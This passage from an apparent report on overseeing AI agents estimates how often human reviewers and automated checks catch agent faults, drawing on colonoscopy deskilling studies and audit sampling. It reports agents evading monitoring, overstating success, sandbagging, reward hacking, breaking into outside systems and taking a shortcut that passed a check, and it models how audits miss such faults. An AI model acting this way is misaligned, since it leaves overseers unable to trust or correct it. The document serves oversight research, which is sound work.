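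Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at least that severe which the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for sessions under the automated check was 2.4%, and the gap appeared at every level of severity. Unlike the trial with 1,053 testers, this comparison covers people's own projects. But it is observational, and the gap could have arisen in several ways even if the check is no better than a person.

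Users chose their own mode. People who work on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work is risky, in which case they would have more serious accidents under either mode. The comparison could also be biased against the automated check, because people who use it leave the agent running for longer and so give it more chances to do harm.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 24 sessions in each mode involve serious harm. If the safety system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm is equally common in both modes. The system might flag more automated sessions if it flags attempts that the check has already blocked. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions of either kind, so readers can't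 rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

Sessions in manual mode may involve little manual review. Manual mode follows the broadest standing rules, which the automated mode sets aside, so some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is therefore between the two modes as people use them. It is a reasonable basis for choosing a default, but it does not show how often reviewers catch harmful actions. A stronger test would randomly assign new users to one of the modes and count serious harms per thousand sessions, including a sample of unflagged sessions.

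### A laboratory that checks its agents' work

A log of approved commands also doesn't show faults that no single command contains. Passi and Singh (2026) describe several such faults in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report on their fieldwork published by the research institute Data & Society. The examples come from a computational biology laboratory where a team tests whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent beforehand with instructions and limits.

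Their auditing example involves fruit flies filmed while a small light turned on and off. An agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team found the error only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

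A user approving this agent's commands one by one might have had no reason to refuse any of them, so a 97% approval rate could be justified even if the analysis was wrong. Auditing the whole path would catch the error, but it takes much longer. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

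For monitoring, the lead researcher showed them a plot from a task in which the agent labels each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg is on the ground. Left and right legs should alternate, so a glance at the plot reveals gross errors, but not a shift of one video frame. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. The team does not watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a live monitor would have to notice, but not how often one would notice it.

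Steering the agent led to an argument about how much of the method the instructions should include. With sparse instructions, the agent had to make its own assumptions, and in one small experiment it did a little worse. Detailed instructions made the agent more expensive to run, and one supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Ordinary users have a related problem, because they save little by delegating if they have to spell out every step.

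These are a handful of cases from one laboratory, with no count of how often the team missed an error, so they can't provide a catch rate. They are useful for choosing which faults to put in a test, since a simulated overseer that sees only isolated commands could never catch the substituted fly.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Passi also wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, so the two works are not independent. They argue that the way companies build agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Users have to pursue a goal while supervising the agent, with more material than anyone can read, and their attention fades. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice and slowly lose the knowledge they need to judge it. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation"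 in 1983, the idea that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they matter most.

Laboratory research on monitoring supports the claim about attention. Their evidence for lost skill is thinner. It includes reviews of other kinds of automation, complaints from programmers who say supervising agents dulls the mind, and early results showing weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures whether people catch fewer of an agent's faults after a year of using one. They also hypothesize that training on tired users' approvals would teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

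Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose measures including breaks, rotation between tasks, planted faults, regular work without AI and having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, but their paper does not test them. Airports have long used planted faults, whereas Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from judging first in a trial with heart sounds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

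They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That may be right, but only measurements over months or years could show it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

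An hour-long experiment will miss deskilling because participants don't have time to lose the skills they arrived with. Over-trust is also easy to mistake for deskilling. It appears while the machine is giving advice, so researchers have to measure lost skill with the machine switched off.

Colonoscopy allows this. A doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, and AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

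*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

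The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. If the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, the proportion of these cases that doctors caught fell by about a fifth. That assumption is critical, because the detection rate also falls when fewer patients have adenomas.

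The centres became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The extra patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

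The results with AI switched on strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, the AI-assisted rate should probably have been above the starting level. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because doctors in the trials' comparison groups had also lost skill. The study included no centres that had never introduced AI, which could have helped to decide between these explanations.

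Two further objections concern what kind of change the study found. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Doctors who hurried would find less without having lost any ability. Three months is also a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill, and Osmani thinks they may just have changed their habits. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and attend to other parts of the job. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need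 when the tool fails. That condition is the more important part of their argument for AI oversight, because overseers are there for the times when the AI fails.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study generates hypotheses but does not settle them.

#### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

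| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed detectably between the first phase and the last. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

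This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31%, which would be a rise. AI also did not raise their detection rate while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it would be unlikely to deskill them. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

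The studies also differed in timing. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, makes that explanation less convincing. One hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in procedures without it did not decline over three years. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

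The September 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* fairly calls these studies inconsistent. Professionals' worries go beyond what has been measured. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

Aviation is the usual comparison for loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann from 2016 as evidence that heavy automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. This supports the general idea that people lose skills they don't practise. But flying by hand depends partly on fine control of movement, while a reviewer's work of noticing that something is wrong and working out why is almost entirely cognitive. A pilot could become clumsier at the controls and still recognise a failing instrument,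 or the reverse, so a measured loss of manual skill cannot be used to estimate how fast a reviewer's skill declines.

### Fitting a simulated deskilled reviewer

Based on the colonoscopy studies, an evaluator might test relative falls in the catch rate from zero to about a fifth. For a reviewer who starts by catching 84% of faults, a fall of a fifth means catching about 67%. The fall in the catch rate does not determine the change in false alarms. If the reviewer began with a d′ of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ could have dropped to 1.4 with false alarms unchanged, or the reviewer could have adopted a stricter criterion, with d′ still at 2 and false alarms down to about 6%. Only the lower d′ would be deskilling as defined here, but an evaluator should run both versions.

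The studies provide even less evidence about how the decline progresses. The Polish figures are one average from before AI was introduced and one from after. The loss of a fifth in three months might be the whole decline or the start of a longer one. Recovery is just as uncertain, so a simulation should include one reviewer whose ability returns when the AI is removed and one whose ability does not.

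Modellers have no comparable series of measurements to fit for people who review code. They could instead use the gap between advanced and intermediate programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, but people who have lost a skill may make different mistakes from people who have not yet learned it.

A company could collect better data from its own staff. It would choose some reviewers at random to do part of their work without AI and let the rest use AI throughout. Every few months, both groups would review work containing planted faults without AI advice, and the company would record catches, false alarms and time spent. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of AI from ordinary improvement with experience, which the Norwegian and Japanese studies could not do. If the company then took AI away for a few months from some of the reviewers who had used it throughout, it could also measure any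 recovery in their skill. It would need to track new employees separately, since people who have always worked with an agent may have no earlier level of skill to return to.

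## Audit sampling when the checker makes mistakes

A company that has measured its reviewers' catch rate still has to decide how much of its agents' work they should read, because they can rarely read all of it. In 2026, after discovering that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity for similar cases. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,000 working years. A simple search for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, cut the number to 9.2 million. Those would still take a person 77 working years, so Claude reviewed them.

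AI readers cost money and make mistakes too. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an AI evaluator, investigated another incident. The incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable. Human reviewers can usually read only a sample of the transcripts and draw conclusions about the rest.

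### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose a share p of all items is faulty, and the checker has a catch rate of c. A randomly chosen item is both faulty and caught with probability pc, so the chance that it reveals nothing is 1 − pc. The chance that n such items all reveal nothing is (1 − pc)ⁿ, which gives

$$\text{chance of finding at least one fault} = 1 - (1 - pc)^n$$

The formula counts only real faults, so somebody has to confirm each report before it counts as a find.

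A fault rate of 1% is a reasonable example. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in about 2%. If 1% of items are faulty and the checker catches each fault with probability c, an auditor needs to sample ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01c) items, rounded up, to have a 95% chance of finding a fault.

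| Catch rate | Items needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 299 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 95% |
| 50% | 598 | 78% |
| 13.6% | 2,202 | 33% |

The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's blind trial of permission prompts. An auditor who reviews a log without interruptions may well do better. But if a team used a standard sampling table to set its sample size at 299, and its auditors were as inattentive as those testers, it would have a one-in-three chance of finding anything.

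### What a clean audit rules out

An audit that finds nothing is good news only if the checker would probably have found something. To see how high the fault rate could still be, set the chance of a clean result to 5% and solve for p. When pc is small, ln(1 − pc) is close to −pc, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

$$(1 - pc)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{nc}$$

If a perfect checker finds no faults in n items, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a clean audit of 300 items, that limit is about 1%. It rises to 2% if the checker catches half of the faults, and to 7.4% if the checker catches 13.6% of them. If the agent took a million actions, the same clean audit is consistent with up to 10,000 faults for the perfect checker and 74,000 for the one with the 13.6% catch rate.

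The catch rate is an estimate. If a company plants 20 faults and its auditors catch 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A cautious reader of the clean audit would use 27%, which raises the limit from 2% to 3.7%. Planting more faults narrows that range and may be a better use of a small company's time than a larger audit.

### Where the formula fails

The calculation assumes a random sample, independent items and a constant catch rate. Each assumption can be badly wrong in an audit of AI agents.

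Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that should have been included, one of which contained a fourth incident. An auditor sampling from the 141,000 could not have found that incident, however large the sample or careful the reader, because a random sample represents only the list it is drawn from.

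Faults are not independent when they cluster. If there are 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and ten sessions are faulty throughout while the rest are sound, one action in a hundred is faulty. An auditor who reads 300 actions from 300 different sessions has a 97% chance of drawing a faulty one, but an auditor who reads three whole sessions, also 300 actions, has a 3% chance. Single actions are harder to judge without their context, though. Some faults also involve no single faulty item. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes failures that become visible only when someone analyses several records together, so a person reading one record at a time has a catch rate of zero for them.

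The checker's misses can cluster too. If a catch rate of 13.6% means about one auditor in seven catches everything and the others catch nothing, a single auditor who reads all 2,202 items has a 13.6% chance of finding a fault, and a larger sample barely helps. Splitting the same items among twenty such auditors raises the chance to 85%. Where auditors may differ this much, adding more of them is better than giving one more to read.

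A larger sample can also lower the catch rate by tiring the checker. Under Turan's fatigue formula with a capacity of 25, an auditor who reads 299 items in one sitting catches 32% of the faults on average, so the chance of finding at least one is 62%, well short of 95%. Reaching 95% in one sitting would take about 1,300 items. Splitting the 299 items across twelve sittings, with full recovery between them, would also reach 95%.

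Each extra item raises even this tired auditor's chance of finding a fault. A larger sample stops helping only when the catch rate falls faster than the sample grows. Suppose a manager doubles an auditor's daily quota from 300 to 600, and the auditor starts to skim, cutting the catch rate from 50% to 20%. The chance of finding a fault then falls from 78% to 70%, even though the reported coverage doubles.

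Agents may respond to audits as well. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, rare random audits can deter misconduct as long as the evidence survives and nobody can learn in advance which items the auditors will select. Stronger auditing also leaves the remaining misconduct better hidden. If that is right, a company that starts auditing more heavily should remeasure any catch rate it measured under lighter auditing.

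### How financial auditors divide the risk

Auditing rules already distinguish errors caused by an unrepresentative sample from errors made in checking it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, accepts some uncertainty because examining everything usually costs more than it is worth. "Sampling risk" is the possibility that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from the sample than from applying the same test to every item. A larger sample reduces this risk. "Nonsampling risk" covers all other audit risk, including the possibility that the auditor reads a document and fails to recognise a misstatement in it, which can happen even if the auditor examines every item.

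In the formula, n governs sampling risk and c governs nonsampling risk. The standard gives detailed guidance on the sample but only one paragraph to nonsampling risk, which it says can be reduced to a negligible level through planning, supervision and the proper running of the firm. An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026. An older appendix to the PCAOB text went further and assumed that nonsampling risk was negligible because of firms' quality controls, which amounts to assuming an ideal reviewer.

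An example in the standard shows how much this assumption can matter. An auditor can tolerate misstatements of up to $50,000 in a $1 million account. The errors found in the sample, scaled up to the whole account, come to $10,000, so the auditor can be reasonably confident that the account is acceptable. The scaling accounts for documents outside the sample, but not for errors the auditor missed in the documents sampled. If the auditor recognises half of the misstated value, the projection should be $20,000, which is still within the limit. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it should be about $74,000, which is over the limit. Trained accountants with the documents in front of them probably catch a much larger share, but the sample alone cannot establish this.

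#### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects a selection of each firm's audits and publishes the share with serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. This share measures how often professional checking falls short of its own standard. It is not a miss rate, because the audited company's accounts may still have been correct.

For the four largest firms, the share was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook, a journalist at Thomson Reuters, reports that the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33% in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. For auditors of brokerage firms, it was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with a negligible nonsampling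 risk.

The fall to 8% has attracted suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the chance of such a drop from random variation alone at about 1 in 14,000, and reports that the existing trend pointed to a figure between 14% and 17%. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced almost all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that the inspectors' superiors may have removed findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff saw improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025. This is consistent with a real change, but the evidence comes from the same regulator.

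Inspectors miss deficient audits too, so the share they report is the true share multiplied by their catch rate. If the regulator's catch rate had fallen to two fifths of the previous year's, the reported share would have dropped from 20% to 8% with no change in the audits. A company whose internal AI audits suddenly look much cleaner faces the same uncertainty, but it can plant faults to find out whether its auditors are catching fewer.

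### Reading the same item twice

Repeat inspection is an obvious remedy for a poor catch rate. If k people check an item and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches a fault is

$$1 - (1 - c)^k$$

Two checkers who each catch half of all faults catch 75% between them, and five catch 97%. Adding checkers also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 16% of sound items and one objection stops an item, two checkers stop 29% of sound items.

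When auditors sample from a large stream of work, reading the same item twice is usually a poor use of time. If 1% of items have faults and each auditor catches 50% of the faults they see, two auditors who both read the same 300 items will find an average of 2.25 faults. If they each read a different 300 items, they will find an average of 3. A second reading makes sense when a fault in a particular item would be too dangerous to miss, or when every item has already been read once.

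Overlapping readings can also be used to estimate the catch rate without planting faults. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose two auditors separately read the same 2,000 items and each finds 10 faults, with 5 found by both. The second auditor found half of the faults the first one found, which suggests a catch rate of 50% and a total of about 20 faults.

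But this works only if the auditors miss faults independently. If 10 of the 20 faults are obvious and 10 are too subtle for either auditor, both will find the same 10. The estimated catch rate will then be 100%, and the estimated number of remaining faults will be zero.

Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, in which auditors looked for deliberate faults in AI research, gives evidence of how much people's misses overlap. They scored each audit by the share of faults it diagnosed, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. A single audit scored 21.9% on average. Taking the better of two audits for each fault raised the score to 33.9%, and pooling all three to six audits of a project raised it to 47.0%. If the misses had been independent and all the faults equally hard, the scores would have been about 39% for two audits and roughly two thirds for the full pool. For 16 of the 33 faults, no auditor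 made even a partial diagnosis.

Repetition helped, but less than the formula predicts. The scores are also optimistic, because they assume that someone can pick out the correct diagnosis from several conflicting reports. A different kind of auditor may add more than another similar one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two faults that every human auditor had missed.

### Letting software choose what people read

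Random sampling will usually miss very rare events. The four incidents Anthropic knew of involved seven runs, and a random sample of one million of its 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The alternative is risk-based selection, in which an automated check scans every transcript and people read the ones it flags.

Its value depends on how many of the flags are correct. If the check flags a share H of faulty items and a share F of sound ones, then

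$$\text{share of flagged items that are faulty} = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

Shenoy and colleagues measured a catch rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 31% in human auditors. If a check with those rates screened 10,000 items, of which 100 were faulty, it would flag 51 faulty items and 3,069 sound ones. Only 1.6% of the flagged items would be faulty, which is hardly better than the 1% in a random sample. People would have to read almost a third of all the items to see half of the faulty ones.

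| Catch rate of the check | False-alarm rate | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 31% | 51 | 3,069 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 80 | about 50 | 62% |

When faults are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate makes flags far more reliable than raising the catch rate does. If one item in a hundred is faulty, a check that catches every fault but wrongly flags 5% of sound items still produces about five false alarms for every fault. More reliable flags may also improve the reader's performance, since people object more readily when faults are common, such as one item in seven rather than one in a hundred.

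Nobody reads the items that the check doesn't flag. In the second row of the table, 20 faults remain among 9,425 unflagged items, or about one in 470. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, a company needs to read a random sample of about 1,400 unflagged items if the reader catches every fault, and twice as many if the reader catches half. That is a lot of reading to find one fault, but a company that reads only flagged items will never learn what kind of fault its check misses.

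Under AS 2315, auditors individually examine the items for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as those large enough to distort the accounts by themselves, and sample the rest. People overseeing a coding agent could sensibly do the same, reading every action that deletes live data, everything else the check flags, and a random sample of what remains.

Anthropic's wider search used a form of risk-based selection. It found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The known incidents served in effect as planted faults, but finding all four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 47%, even if they were typical of the incidents the search might have missed. They may not have been typical, because the people who designed the search already knew about them.

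### AI auditors and their false alarms

Hall and Thompson tested whether AI models could do this kind of screening. They used agent records that METR (2025) had released, with labels for two kinds of misconduct: "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to get a good score on a task, and "sandbagging", in which it deliberately performs below its ability. METR's best AI monitors had caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct while wrongly flagging 5% of sound records.

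When Hall and Thompson added newer models and again fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Raising the catch rate further produced more false alarms. They conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

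Such auditors look more precise in tests than they would be in use, because the tests contain a larger share of faulty records. METR evaluated its monitors on records that people had checked by hand, 1,676 with misconduct or other notable behaviour and 1,014 without. On that mix, an auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would be correct in about 96% of its flags. In a stream where 1% of records are faulty, about 14% of the same auditor's flags would be correct, and at the 2% rate that Zhang found for each behaviour, about 25% would be.

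OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of records were faulty. If only 1% were faulty, the same auditor would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

Auditors may also catch real misconduct less often than these rates suggest. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and no severe natural examples of sandbagging. It produced most of its sandbagging examples by instructing a model to misbehave and then removing mentions of the instructions from the record. METR warns that these examples are often obvious. AI auditors can also be too trusting. In its incident investigation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was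 reviewing.

Training can reduce false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for investigating other models with planted misbehaviour. Under their first reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A scheme that compared pairs of investigations was more robust, but the training still had to include models with nothing wrong to keep false alarms low. Human auditors who practise only on faulty work might also learn to raise false alarms.

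Hall and Thompson's more hopeful conclusion, that AI auditors can estimate how common misconduct is, holds only when the false-alarm rate is known precisely. The calculation subtracts the expected false alarms from the flags:

$$p = \frac{\text{share of items flagged} - F}{H - F}$$

If an auditor with a hit rate (H) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 5% flags 5.75% of items, the estimated fault rate is 1%. About five of those 5.75 percentage points are false alarms, so a small error in F changes the estimate a lot. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate on about 1,000 sound records leaves a margin of roughly plus or minus 1.3 points, which grows to 1.8 points in the estimated fault rate. The true fault rate could then be anything from zero to nearly 3%. The method works well when misconduct occurs in 10% of sessions, but poorly when it occurs in 1%. For rare faults, a company would do better to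 have people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged items, then correct both counts for the faults those people miss.

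## How far a realistic reviewer changes the estimate

A clean audit is less reassuring when reviewers have a poor catch rate, and the correction is to divide by that rate. When people approve actions before they run, the size of the correction depends on how much power the design gives them, so the same reviewers can barely change one design's escape rate but greatly increase another's.

### The same testers in two designs

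In Anthropic's blind trial, a tester and the automated check both judged each of 1,053 dangerous commands, so their decisions can be compared directly. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The numbers of commands that both rejected and that both allowed can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
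|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

In the first design, either the person or the check can block a command, so only the 110 commands (10.4%) that both let through escape. In the second, the check flags commands and a person has to confirm each block, so the system stops only the 137 commands that both flagged, and 87.0% escape. With an ideal reviewer, who confirms every correct flag, only the 116 commands (11.0%) that the check missed would escape.

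With reviewers like the testers, adding the confirmation step lets through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check does alone. An evaluator who assumed an ideal reviewer would have good reason to add the step, because that reviewer would release sound commands the check had blocked by mistake and no dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic has published, the check would block about 9 of those and 40 sound commands. A person who approves 97% of sound commands would release about 39 of the 40, but a person who judged like the testers would also release 7 or 8 of the 9 dangerous ones.

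The 87% escape rate is a stress case, not a forecast, because the testers saw the dangerous command as one more routine prompt. Someone who has to confirm a block knows that the software has flagged the command. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, warned code reviewers found one planted flaw 46% of the time and the other 61% of the time. If people caught flagged commands at those rates, between 46% and 59% of all dangerous commands would escape. That is much lower than 87%, but at least four times the escape rate of the check alone.

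Real products can fall between the two designs. When Claude Code's automated check blocks something, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for the go-ahead. If users have the final say on a share *g* of the blocked commands, and decide as the testers did, then

$$\text{escape rate} = \frac{116 + 800g}{1053}$$

Handing users about one block in seven would double the escape rate.

### Misses that overlap

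Testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%, which still excludes 13.6%. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and software.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that evaluators should judge a person and an AI together, because an imperfect AI can still catch what a tired person misses. In the paper's example, a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If fatigue cuts the person's detection rate to 50%, they would miss 15%. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the two miss hazards independently. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and wants benchmarks to measure them, but the example doesn't include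 them.

In the trial, multiplying the two parties' miss rates gives an escape rate of 9.5% when either can block, compared with the actual 10.4%. That estimate is close enough for most purposes, but not for judging whether the human reviewer is worth having, because it implies that people made about 16 extra catches when they made 6.

### Does the better design stay better?

The earlier example used Turan's formula to model a reviewer who tires. In that example, a filter that cut a queue of 100 actions to 50 and kept 80% of the dangerous ones raised the share of dangerous actions caught by 14 points, from 55.6% to 69.6%.

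The trial's catch rates can replace the formula. As a simplification, suppose the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Over 100 prompts, the average is 11%. With the filter, the reviewer sees 80% of the dangerous actions and catches 17% of those, for a total of 13.6%. (It is a coincidence that this equals the trial's overall catch rate.)

With the trial's rates, the filter still catches more of the danger than the other design, although both miss more than 86% of it. The filter's lead shrinks from 14 percentage points under the formula to 2.6, but its relative gain barely changes, from 25% more catches to 24%.

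A worse filter reverses the order. The filter helps only when

$$\text{share of dangerous actions kept} > \frac{\text{average catch rate over 100 prompts}}{\text{average catch rate over 50 prompts}}$$

The break-even share is 64% under the formula and 65% with the trial's rates, so a filter that kept only 60% of the dangerous actions would lose in both cases. The starting catch rate cancels out of the fraction, so the break-even share depends on the proportion by which the reviewer's catch rate declines. The two shares are close because these two reviewers happen to decline by similar proportions.

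The ranking is less secure than that agreement suggests, because the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers got past 50 prompts. If each person's catch rate was constant, any filter that dropped a dangerous action would do harm. The 80% filter wins only if individual testers' catch rate falls below 10.2% after 50 prompts, so at least 57% of the reported fall must come from individuals getting worse. The published results don't show whether it does.

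In Turan's own simulation, the best policy also changes less than the escape rate when the reviewer's assumed capacity changes. When that capacity rose from 10 reviews to 50, the best share of actions to escalate rose only from 64% to 72%, while the share of dangerous actions let through fell from 56% to 22%. Someone unsure of the reviewer's capacity could choose a threshold fairly confidently but could not say how safe the system would be. All these runs assume the same shape for the decline in the reviewer's performance, so they don't test what happens if that shape is wrong.

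The filter kept its lead because a weaker reviewer lowered the totals of both policies by about the same proportion. The confirmation step lost its advantage because the alternative, the check alone, doesn't depend on a reviewer. Rankings are most likely to change when one design relies on people much more than the other.

### The nuclear precedent

A nuclear reactor's risk assessment has to include the probability that operators make a mistake during an emergency. Emergencies are too rare for engineers to measure this probability directly, so for decades they have estimated it with methods known as human reliability analysis.

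One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts with a nominal error rate for each type of task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, available time and fitness for duty. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, list eight such factors, whose multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance. The nominal rate for a simple action is one error in a thousand. If stress doubles that rate and poor fitness multiplies it by five, it rises to one in a hundred.

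Multiplying the error rate like this works for rare errors, but a tenfold increase for fatigue and a deadline would turn a 16% miss rate into an impossible 160%. An evaluator could instead multiply the odds of a miss by ten, which would raise the miss rate from 16% to 66%. But nobody has measured what the factor should be for people reviewing an agent's work.

#### A formula for dependence

An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has a formula for errors that are not independent. If the second of two people would normally fail with probability *k*, then after the first has failed,

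$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = a + (1 - a)\,k$$

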